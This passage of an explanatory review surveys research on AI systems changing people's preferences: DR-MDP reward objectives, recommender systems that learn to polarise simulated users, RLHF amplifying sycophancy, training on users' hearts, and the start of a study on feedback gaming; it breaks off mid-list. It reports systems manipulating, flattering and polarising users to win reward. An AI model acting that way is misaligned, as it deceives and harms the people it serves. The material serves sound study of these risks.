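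| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The example is normatively ambiguous. Over three steps, natural Bob would give a total of 30 to a system that always did nothing and −300 to one that always showed him conspiracy theories. Bob the conspiracy theorist would give −300 to the first system and 300 to the second.

One way to choose between these evaluations is to score each step by the person's cognitive state at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective. Over a horizon of H steps, the system maximises the expected value of

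U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Maximising people's satisfaction at each moment may seem a natural objective. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to it, since each click depends on what the user is like when she clicks. Designers could instead evaluate every moment by the person's first or last reward function, but this leads to other difficulties.

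Under real-time reward, the first conspiracy theory earns −100 points because natural Bob evaluates it. Each later one earns 100 points because Bob evaluates it as a conspiracy theorist. Over a horizon of H steps, a system that shows him a conspiracy theory at every step therefore earns 100 × (H − 2) points, and one that does nothing earns 10 × H. With two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 points and doing nothing earns 20. With three steps, influencing him earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, and influencing him also earns more at every longer horizon.

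Natural Bob's objection counts only once in the total, however long the horizon is. Even if he had scored the first conspiracy theory at −1,000, influencing him would still have earned more reward over horizons of 13 steps or more.

Carroll and colleagues argue that Bob being much happier with the result would justify influencing him only under two disputed assumptions: that a person's rewards can be added up over time, and that numbers from different cognitive states are on the same scale. Letting Bob make his objection larger in proportion to the horizon would not help, because Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own numbers, and natural Bob could raise his again, without end.

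In another example, real-time reward favours influence that no version of the person wants. Before any influence, the person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0. Afterwards, the person gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. But over three steps, inaction earns 15 points, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains because the influenced person gives both actions 20 more points.

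### Why a long enough horizon favours influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that Bob's case is not a peculiarity of the numbers. Their theorem applies to what they call a finite 2-reward DR-MDP, which meets these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The person has just two possible cognitive states, the original one and the influenced one, and starts in the original one.
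- Nothing happens at random.
- The only way to change the person is to take a particular influence action in a particular state, which the system is able to reach.
- Once influenced, the person never returns to the original cognitive state.

Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. The theorem says that real-time reward creates an influence incentive at a sufficiently long horizon if, for some policy and some positive number ε,

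r̄ (after influence) − highest r̄ (without influence) > ε

Changing a person's preferences therefore earns more reward if the changed person yields even slightly more reward in the long run. This is true however much the person dislikes being influenced, and even if their original self would disapprove of the result.

The earlier example of the classical listener shows why, if we assume that she never goes back to classical once she prefers jazz. If the assistant plays jazz, it earns nothing for the first five days, when classical would have earned it 5 × 6 = 30 points. From then on, it earns 10 points a day instead of 6. After 12 days it has 70 points, compared with 72 for playing only classical, but after 13 days it is ahead by 80 to 78.

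The proof works in the same way. The system needs a fixed number of steps to reach the state in which it can influence the person, so the reward it loses along the way is also fixed. After the influence, it gains an average of more than ε extra reward per step, so its total gain keeps growing and eventually exceeds the loss. Only finitely many policies never influence the person, so some horizon is long enough for influence to earn more reward than any of them.

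Bob does not quite meet the last condition, because he recovers as soon as the system does nothing. This makes little difference under real-time reward, because the system can earn more by continuing.

The theorem does not quantify "sufficiently long", and it is about the best policy, which a system may not find in training. If influencing preferences takes months of subtle steps, training might never produce a policy that does it.

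### How a longer horizon can help or harm

Researchers had disagreed about how the horizon affects influence. Some recommended short horizons to avoid influence, while others gave examples of it at a horizon of one step or suggested that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by describing three effects, which can occur together.

The horizon limits what influence is possible. If it takes five days of jazz to change a listener's taste, an assistant whose training episodes last three days cannot complete the change within an episode, so training cannot reward it. Longer horizons allow more kinds of influence without ruling out any that were possible before.

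The horizon also determines whether the system has time to make up for the reward it loses by influencing someone. With two steps, the system could already turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it would need a third step to earn more reward by doing so.

Both of these effects are reasons to keep the horizon short. The third is a reason to lengthen it, because a short horizon can leave out the long-term harm of influence. The standard example is clickbait, a headline that attracts a click with a promise the article does not keep. Suppose a trusting reader gives 2 points for an ordinary news story and 3 for clickbait, but one clickbait story destroys her trust, and she gives 1 point for anything after it. A system with a horizon of one step shows her clickbait. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait earns 3 + 9 = 12 points, while showing nine news stories and then clickbait earns 18 + 3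 = 21.

The best ten-step policy still ends with clickbait, because the harm from the last step falls outside the horizon. A system that replanned ten steps ahead at every step would never reach the last step of its plan, so it would show her news every time. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

This third effect depends on the harm eventually reducing the reward. A disillusioned reader clicks less, so a system that maximises clicks over a long period is rewarded for keeping her trust. But Bob gives the system more reward after it has changed him. Lengthening the horizon does not make changing him less rewarding, because his original evaluation no longer counts.

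The three effects can make influence worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, the system needs two steps to influence the person and loses 10 points on each. It then earns 9 points on the next step and one point less on each step after that, while inaction earns 1 point per step. The system cannot change the person within one step, and with a horizon of two to five steps it would earn less by doing so than by inaction. Influence is the best policy from 6 to 15 steps, and inaction is best again from 16. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one, though they do not expect to see such a pattern in practice.

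A real product can influence its users in many ways at once, and the horizon that best prevents one kind of influence may encourage another. If designers lengthen a recommender system's horizon to get rid of clickbait, the system may learn to make people addicted, which takes longer but earns more reward. Shortening the horizon to prevent addiction may bring the clickbait back.

### Short-sighted systems

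The most drastic way to limit the horizon is to make it a single step. Under a myopic objective, a system always chooses the action that the person will evaluate most highly now:

maximise R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) at each step t

This protects Bob as long as he is in his natural state, because doing nothing is worth 10 and showing him conspiracy theories is worth −100. But if Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist for some other reason, the myopic system shows him more conspiracy theories, because doing so now earns 100 instead of −100. He would have recovered if it had done nothing. Clickbait is also optimal at a horizon of one step. A tutor or therapist that cannot take account of next week would be much less useful, so designers may not want to accept the restriction.

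It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, for example, YouTube chose recommendations to maximise how long a user would keep watching in a session. Such a system picks one video at a time without planning, but the watch time it predicts depends on everything that happens later in the session, including its own later recommendations.

Suppose the developers repeatedly deploy the system, record the sessions and retrain the predictions. If a video tends to put people in a state in which the following recommendations keep them watching, the new predictions will favour that video. This cycle is called policy improvement, a standard method of reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues point out that it converges to the policy that maximises watch time over the whole session if the predictions are accurate enough. The effective horizon is then as long as the session, although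 each choice looks short-sighted. They add that several things may weaken the effect: accurate predictions are hard to obtain, users' habits keep shifting, and real recommender systems also filter and reorder the results.

### Incentives that a training method can reveal

Four years before the DR-MDP, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how a short-sighted system can start to act as if it were far-sighted. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes, such as a change in what its users click on. A system has an incentive for such a shift if the shift would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method would not lead the system to act on it, even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

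Krueger and colleagues devised small tests to find out whether a training method hides such an incentive. In one of them, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on what it did at the previous step:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more now, whatever the learner did before, but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers trained learners only on immediate reward, so they wanted to see defection. A learner that cooperated was giving up reward now to improve its own future situation, as it would have to do to change a user's preferences.

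With an ordinary learning method, the learners almost always defected. When the researchers added population-based training, large populations often learned to cooperate, although the reward was unchanged. This method trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and varies settings such as the learning rate.

One reason is that the copying selected for benefits further in the future than the individual learners optimized for. If several steps pass before the learners are compared, those that cooperated earlier tend to be in a better position. But cooperation also appeared when the copying took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that a learner inclined to cooperate probably did so on the previous step, which raises its current reward.

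The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning estimates the value of each available action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. A Q-learner trained on immediate reward alone kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It seldom switched actions, so its estimates mostly reflected the 0 it got for cooperating repeatedly and the −0.5 it got for defecting repeatedly.

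A second experiment simulated a news site. Showing an article to one type of user always increased that type's interest in the article's topic. Users came back more often if the top article interested them, and less often if it did not. The recommender system only had to predict what people would click on. With population-based training, its accuracy improved faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained in the audience.

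The site could therefore make clicks more predictable either by changing its users' interests or by driving some users away. If a platform sees its average user's interests shift, the reason may be that users with other interests left, even if no individual's interests changed.

The researchers built these effects on users into the simulation, so the experiment is not evidence that real news sites have them. It does show that changing the training method can increase the shift while the performance measure stays the same. Population-based training increased the shift only in recommender systems with accuracy above 60%. At lower accuracy, it caused less shift than ordinary training.

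Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. They moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that if one learner invested in the future, another would get the benefit. In the small tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well on the simulated news site.

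They also distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to keep those preferences as they are. The first is often better, because people should still be able to change their minds when they encounter good arguments or evidence.

### Polarising simulated readers

Krueger and colleagues had not used the kind of reinforcement learning that developers of recommender systems were adopting. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) set out to fill this gap in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They define user tampering as a recommender system changing its users' opinions as part of a policy to increase long-term engagement.

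In one example, two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has the same record of both, but they will respond differently to an article about national politics. A correct account of what causes clicks must therefore include opinions that the system does not observe.

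Kasirzadeh and Evans drew these causes as a diagram with arrows between them. One path leads from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks, and then to the reward. User tampering is "learnable" if such a path exists and the system can increase its reward through it, although a particular system may not learn to do so. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have learned to make had its recommendations never affected users' opinions.

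They distinguish this from tampering with the reward function. The system counts clicks correctly and does not change how many points a click is worth, but it changes how the user, who is part of the environment, will respond. Several remedies for reward tampering work only if people's real preferences leave no trace in the states the system observes. A recommender system cannot meet this condition because it learns from records of what people clicked.

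To see whether a system would exploit the opportunity, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each of the five simulated users has a probability of clicking on posts from each source. The "strong left" user, for example, starts at 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for the other two. When users see a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarised, but they greatly simplified the effect.

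Showing a right-wing post to the "strong left" user reduces the system's expected clicks by 0.3. Once she has reached the maximum, however, every left-wing post brings in 0.35 more expected clicks than it would have at the start. Over a long enough horizon, these gains can again outweigh the short-term loss.

The recommender learned a three-phase policy through Q-learning. In roughly the first quarter of the posts, it tested how the user responded to different sources. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing and right-wing users posts from the other side. In the second half, it showed them posts from their own side, which they were by then more likely to click on. It did not try to polarise the centrist user, who could not be polarised under the simulation's rules. It applied the same phases to four users who had not been part of the training, and learned similar policies each time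 the researchers retrained it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a simple alternative that recommended posts at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had done best. The alternative earned a similar number of clicks, which they take as a sign that a system can do well without exploiting user tampering. But about a third of its random posts came from the opposing side, so it also polarised users somewhat, though by accident. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how many clicks a system could get without polarising anyone.

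In this simulation, a user's opinion is only a probability of clicking. The researchers use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, so the result does not show which of them a real system would change. They acknowledge that 30 posts and five simulated users are far from a commercial platform, and that they used a simple version of Q-learning instead of the deep version that industry uses. They chose the simple version because it provably approaches the best policy, so it would find user tampering if that earned more reward.

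How much of this applies to a real product depends on how its developers train it. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most recommender systems in use still optimised engagement only one step at a time, despite growing interest in reinforcement learning.

### Making the person part of the state

A specialist might object that this doesn't require a new kind of model, because the state of an ordinary MDP can include the person's cognitive state. A single fixed reward function that depends on both the world and the person would then replace the changing rewards.

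Carroll and colleagues agree that this is mathematically possible. They prove that designers who have chosen an objective can always convert a DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP with the same best policies. For real-time reward, adding the current θ to the state is enough. Other objectives may require the state to include the whole history.

But the conversion only works after the designers have chosen an objective. If they put Bob's cognitive state into the state of an ordinary MDP, they need a single reward for showing him conspiracy theories when he is a conspiracy theorist. If they use his evaluation at that moment, the reward is 100. If they use natural Bob's evaluation, it is −100, because natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to like them. The first choice is the real-time objective, which favours influencing Bob, while the second favours doing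 nothing.

An ordinary MDP can represent either choice, but nothing in it favors one over the other. It also makes the choice harder to notice, because it includes only one reward where two versions of Bob disagree, while a DR-MDP keeps both rewards.

As with the music listener, more data would not settle the question, because Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the designers already know every reward function and exactly how the system's actions change the person.

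### What would doing nothing mean?

The definition of influence depends on the inaction policy, and for many products it is unclear what that policy would be. A robot can stand still, but a news feed has to show its articles in some order, and any order may affect its readers. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranked stories by users' votes would show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

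Whether a system counts as having changed someone's preferences, and in which direction, can depend on what its designers define as inaction. Suppose a reader becomes more interested in politics the more political stories she sees, and 20% of the stories in her feed are political. The system has increased her interest compared with having no feed, but reduced it compared with a feed that shows every story in order of publication, if 40% of those stories are political. If the designers define inaction as whatever the feed did last year, the system may have had no influence at all.

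For a chatbot, doing nothing could mean giving no answer, giving a bare factual answer, or not existing. Someone who asks whether to leave her job and gets no reply might turn to a friend, a book or another chatbot, each of which would affect her differently. To say how the chatbot influenced her, researchers must choose which of these cases to compare it with.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a definition of exploiting user tampering that doesn't require an inaction policy. They compare the system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect opinions. In a simulation, researchers can create that world by switching off the rule for polarisation. They can't switch off the effect on real readers, so outside a simulation this comparison is no easier to make than one with an inaction policy.

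Carroll and colleagues keep the inaction policy because it is useful for theoretical analysis and because researchers have found ways to approximate it in particular settings. They recommend more caution about influence where designers find it especially hard to define inaction.

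## Which preferences does training on human feedback serve?

Bob's designers had to choose whether natural Bob or Bob the conspiracy theorist should evaluate the system. Developers who train a model on human feedback make a similar choice, perhaps without realizing it, when they decide at what point to ask people for their judgement. Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods come close to serving either the preferences people have at the end of an interaction or those they had at the start. Both kinds of method can reward a system for influencing people.

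### Judging an answer after reading it

In standard RLHF, contractors read several answers and then say which is best. Suppose someone has asked how to learn Spanish, and the contractor favours conversation classes. One answer recommends classes, and another recommends flashcards so confidently that the contractor comes to prefer them. The comparison records this new preference, even though the answer about classes was better by the preference the contractor held before reading.

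Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding objective final reward. Over a horizon of H steps, the system maximises the expected value of

U_FR = R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ_H(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_H(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Final reward uses θ_H, the person's cognitive state at the end, to evaluate every step, including those taken while the person still thought differently. People often learn what they want as they go, which is a good reason to judge in hindsight. A patient who dreaded physiotherapy may be glad of it afterwards. But final reward gives a system just as much credit if the person is glad only because the system manipulated them.

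Under real-time reward, influencing Bob scores higher than doing nothing only over three steps or more, because natural Bob scores the first step at −100. Under final reward, a single step is enough. Showing him a conspiracy theory turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores that step at 100, while doing nothing is worth 10. A short horizon therefore doesn't prevent the system from influencing people if they judge it after it has persuaded them.

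To fit RLHF into this formula, Carroll and colleagues count each token (a word or piece of a word) as one step, so H is the length of the answer in tokens. They admit that this stretches the idea of preference change, since each token may then shift the contractor's preferences a little. They also have to assume that contractors' preferences return to the same starting point before they read the next answer.

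If the whole answer counts as one step instead, RLHF looks more like the myopic objective. The two objectives then differ only in whether the person evaluates the step with the preferences they had before it (R_θ₀) or after it (R_θ₁). For Bob, this is the difference between −100 and 100. Carroll and colleagues leave open which of the two a reward model learns. Contractors rank answers they have already read, so R_θ₁ seems the better description whenever an answer can change their minds.

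RLHF rewards a model for persuading contractors with sound arguments. Unless developers take precautions, it may also reward the model for winning them over with flattery, an air of authority or the omission of inconvenient facts, because the comparison records only which answer a contractor preferred, not why.

### Preferences recorded at the start

Developers could avoid rewarding persuasion in this way by finding out what a person wants beforehand and sticking to it. Carroll and colleagues call this objective initial reward:

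U_IR = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ₀(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

This objective scores every step according to the person's initial cognitive state, θ₀. Developers approximate it if they train a reward model on someone's present judgements, freeze that model, and then use it to train a system over long simulated interactions.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. The developers fit a reward model to his current preferences and train the chatbot to score well on it over many turns of conversation. But at the time, Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. Say he believes that he should avoid other people whenever he feels anxious. The reward model then gives high scores to replies that support avoidance throughout the conversation. If Charlie begins to doubt this belief partway through, replies that take his doubts seriously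 score badly. The chatbot may keep encouraging a habit that he would otherwise have come to question.

This is reward lock-in, in which a system holds a person to preferences recorded earlier, even after that person changes their mind. Carroll and colleagues adapted the term from "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could fix a society's values in place. Their version concerns one person over the course of an interaction.

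The chatbot receives no reward for Charlie's continued agreement, because his later evaluations do not count towards the total reward. His preferences stay the same because the replies that score highest under the frozen reward model also happen to preserve them. Bob would likewise remain a conspiracy theorist if the developers had recorded his preferences while he was one. If he recovered, the best policy under initial reward would be to show him conspiracy theories again, even though he would now object.

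A frozen reward model can also leave out harm that a longer horizon would otherwise reveal. In the clickbait example, a reward model fitted while the reader trusts the site assigns 30 points to ten clickbait stories and 20 to ten news stories, although she would give the clickbait stories only 12. The system keeps showing her clickbait however long the horizon, because the reward model is never updated to reflect her loss of trust.

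### The reluctant poet

A system that serves only a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will find that he hates it.

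The ambitious Derek's reward function favours encouraging him, so an assistant that maximises initial reward gets him to write poetry and keeps him at it. This makes him want to stop, a change in the opposite direction from lock-in. He now evaluates each further step of encouragement at −10, so 30 steps total −300 for him, but the assistant's objective still counts each one as a success. The assistant would act the same way if he evaluated each step at −1,000, so maximising initial reward can be arbitrarily bad by the person's own later evaluations.

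Some people would still side with the younger Derek, who accepted that poetry might make him unhappy. Carroll and colleagues reply that it seems wrong for a system to lead someone into constant dissatisfaction for the sake of a goal they no longer have. The designers chose initial reward to avoid having to think about changes in Derek's preferences, but the assistant still changed them.

### Why retraining need not help

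Collecting new feedback and fitting a new reward model every few weeks would help Derek somewhat. Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy for a system that plans afresh at every step, using the person's reward function at that moment. Such an assistant would stop encouraging Derek once he disliked being a poet, but it would already have made him one, because his ambition would still count at the start.

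Retraining helps Charlie less. If the chatbot has kept him convinced that avoiding people is sensible, he will say so again when the developers ask, and the new reward model will resemble the old one. Bob the conspiracy theorist would likewise ask for more conspiracy theories. Retraining can pick up only the changes of mind that people express, so it can't account for those the system has prevented.

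### How exact are these comparisons?

The point at which people give feedback does not settle the objective by itself. It also matters what developers do with the feedback, as Carroll and colleagues' examples show:

| When people give feedback | What training maximises | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| After reading a single answer | The score of that answer | Final reward if each token is a step, myopic reward if the answer is |
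| After each answer in a conversation | The sum of the scores over the conversation | Real-time reward |
| Once, at the end of a conversation | The score of the whole conversation | Final reward |
| Before a long interaction | The score of the whole interaction | Initial reward |

These comparisons depend on three simplifying assumptions. The information available to the system must reveal the cognitive state of the person giving feedback. People in the same cognitive state must respond to the system in the same way, since developers usually pool feedback from many people. Training must cover enough situations and cognitive states for the system to behave similarly with new users.

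A recommender system can plausibly infer a good deal about a user from years of clicks, but a system trained on contractors' ratings is much less likely to infer much about each contractor, because a prompt and an answer contain almost no information about the person who will rate them. The feedback therefore mixes the preferences of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues cite a result that, under weaker assumptions, RLHF combines different people's preferences in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every option ranked below it. They doubt that a mixture nobody designed would weigh people's earlier and later selves correctly, so they regard their comparisons as favourable to current methods. Their expectation is reasonable, but they do not prove it.

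They also say that technical precision is not their main aim in this part of the paper. Their comparisons identify whose evaluations a training method would count under ideal conditions, but do not predict how much a trained model will actually influence anyone.

### When training makes a model agree more

Carroll and colleagues give sycophancy as an example of what final reward can lead to, since flattery can win over a judge. But a model can also earn a good rating just by agreeing with what people already think. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes this agreement more common. They define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief expressed in the user's prompt.

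One of their prompts asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that the user thinks the answer is yes. (It is no.) Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them, and let r be the reward model's score. The best policy under RLHF multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If k stands for 1/β, a larger k means that training pushes harder towards high scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that

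change in the probability of agreeing = Cov(A, exp(k × r)) / average of exp(k × r)

The covariance, Cov, and the average are both over the answers that the original model would give. The covariance is positive if answers that agree with the user tend to have larger values of exp(k × r) than answers that correct the user. Training then makes agreement more common. If the covariance is negative, training makes agreement rarer.

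Suppose the original model agrees with the user 20% of the time, and that every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correcting answer 0. With k at 1, training multiplies the weight of an agreeing answer by 2.72 and leaves that of a correcting answer unchanged. The new probability of agreeing is

(0.2 × 2.72) / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.54 / 1.34 = 40%

The formula gives the same result. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72, or about 0.27, and dividing it by 1.34 gives an increase of 20 percentage points. If k were 2, the model would agree 65% of the time.

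The effect is small if the original model hardly ever agrees, for example because it reliably states the facts whatever the user believes. Starting from 1%, the same scores and a k of 1 would raise agreement to only 2.7%.

When k is small, the condition becomes simpler. Training increases agreement if

average score of agreeing answers > average score of correcting answers

Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap. If p is the original probability of agreeing, that probability rises by approximately k × p × (1 − p) × gap. In the example, where k is 0.1, it rises by 1.6 percentage points.

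Average scores can be misleading when training is stronger (a larger k), because exp(k × r) then gives a few very high scores most of the weight. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while 95% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 5% score 10, so that correcting answers average only 0.5. With k at 0.1, agreement rises slightly, from 20% to 20.3%. With k at 1, it falls below 0.1%, because the model almost always gives the correcting answers that score 10. A few agreeing answers with extremely high scores could instead raise agreement.

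### From raters' choices to the reward gap

One measure of raters' bias is the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices exactly, this average equals the mean reward gap. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time in every pair, the gap is about 1, which is the gap that doubled agreement from 20% to 40%.

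Gentle training can reduce agreement even when raters choose it more often than not. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers each win 60% of their comparisons with correcting answers, but the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%. Raters then choose the agreeing answer 54% of the time. But the average log-odds of an agreeing answer winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower than correction on average, and gentle training reduces it.

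When the Bradley-Terry model does not fit, the bias and the gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues show that a positive bias still guarantees a positive gap if the bias is large enough compared with the model's errors.

Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, even when they do not share the user's belief. They might also share the user's mistake and prefer the answer they think is true. The answer does not have to change the rater's mind in either case. The reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then pushes the AI system towards agreeing with users.

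Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are, using factual questions to which they had added either a hint of the user's opinion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

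They then tested whether the gap predicted the effect of selecting for high scores. A language model wrote several answers to each prompt, and they kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less likely on prompts where it favoured correction. They also found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

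The 30 to 40% share is a rough guide at best. The researchers asked for one set of answers that supported the user and another that put accuracy first. The supportive answers may have scored better partly because they sounded more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. The three reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, were also much smaller than some that companies use.

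### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Corrections keep their original scores. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

λ = (1/k) × log(average of exp(k × r) for agreeing answers / average of exp(k × r) for correcting answers)

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example about muscle and fat, λ is 1, which lowers the score of agreeing answers from 1 to 0. After training, the model still agrees 20% of the time, as it did originally, so the penalty does not remove existing sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that do not increase agreement, the policy trained with this penalty is closest to the one that ordinary RLHF would produce.

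A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so they also derive a single penalty that holds agreement constant on average. They tested neither version, but they cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that selecting high-scoring answers then produced less sycophancy. It is not yet known whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

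Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement. It can be hard to tell from neutrality when an answer only hints at it or conveys it through the choice of facts. A model in training might also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

Preferences pose a further difficulty because the penalty applies only where the user's belief is false. Developers can look up whether muscle turns into fat, but not whether Alice should want fast food. An assistant that goes along with her may be respecting her wishes, and a general penalty on agreement would punish that too.

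### Contractors, users and single replies

One objection is that the people who judge a model in RLHF are usually not the people who use it. If training rewards a model for persuading its judges, the person it learns to persuade is a contractor who spends a few minutes on an answer to someone else's question. Standard RLHF also scores one reply at a time, so it can't reward a change in a user's preferences that takes months of conversation.

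Carroll and colleagues accept that when contractors rather than users give the feedback, the direct incentive is to influence the contractors. They add that this may correspond to particular incentives to influence users, but leave the details to future work. A confident tone that persuades contractors could well persuade users too. This would be a side effect, and training would not correct for how users responded.

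The objection has less force when users provide the feedback themselves. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a language model on the reactions of people using the company's Meta AI chatbot. Users can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then combined its score with separate helpfulness and safety scores based on paid annotators' judgements.

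In a test on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version of the model, giving the heart score a small weight increased the rate of hearts by 9.7%. Tripling that weight brought the increase to 28%, which would mean going from about 10 to 13 hearts per 10,000 replies. Most visibly, the model sounded more positive and bubbly. Its helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model learned to end replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals.

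In this method, the user judges a reply after reading it, much as in Carroll and colleagues' account of final reward. But each heart counts for only one reply. The reward model reads up to ten turns of the conversation before that reply, which can help it favour replies that suit this particular user, but it does not give a reply credit for making the user easier to please next week. An increase in hearts also does not show that anyone's preferences changed, since a warmer tone may have pleased people without changing what they prefer.

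Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that training on users' own ratings will produce more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent raters. Users who hold a false belief are likely to reveal it in their question and then prefer the answer that confirms it. An independent rater may not share the belief.

Developers can also train a model without ratings, by using what users write next, as Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) do in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains, "I said YES or NO only." The method shows the model this complaint and recalculates how probable each word of its original reply would have been with the complaint in view. Training then makes a word rarer in future replies if the complaint lowered its probability, and more common if the complaint raised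 it. Under idealised assumptions, this amounts to maximising the user's own reward function, without anyone writing that function down or fitting a reward model.

Training on about 14,000 real conversations improved how well several models followed instructions. The researchers also used the method to adapt a model continually to individual users, but these users were simulated. If a real user like Charlie thanked the chatbot for supporting his avoidance, he would teach it to do so again. Frequent updates would not help him if that support kept him from changing his mind. They would help Derek more, because he could complain that he was sick of poetry and the model would learn from his complaint.

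Kleine Buening and colleagues' method also learns about each reply only from the next message. Memory lets a chatbot draw on earlier conversations, which gives it more information about a user's opinions and makes them easier to match. It does not extend the period over which training evaluates a reply's effects.

The horizon becomes longer if developers choose a signal that depends on later events. One possible signal that Han and colleagues mention is whether a user comes back the next day. A reward model that predicted this would score a reply higher for making users more likely to return, even if the reply did so by changing what they want. YouTube's predictions of watch time similarly covered the rest of a session. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They warn that such long-term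 outcomes are much harder to predict directly.

It is unclear how many products train in these ways. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues wrote that training on a user's ratings throughout a conversation was not known to be common practice. In 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues still described the information in users' follow-up messages as "typically discarded". Meta's experiment shows that at least one large company has trained a model on users' reactions and tested it on live users.

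## What happens when models are trained on users' approval?

When Meta trained its chatbot to earn hearts from users, their approval was only part of the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studies what a model learns when approval is the whole reward and some users approve of replies that harm them. The paper finds that the model learns feedback gaming, which is getting good ratings in ways the rater would reject if they understood them.

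### Training on simulated thumbs

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Each round of training then had four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to thousands of simulated users, each in a new situation.
2. A language model that plays the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
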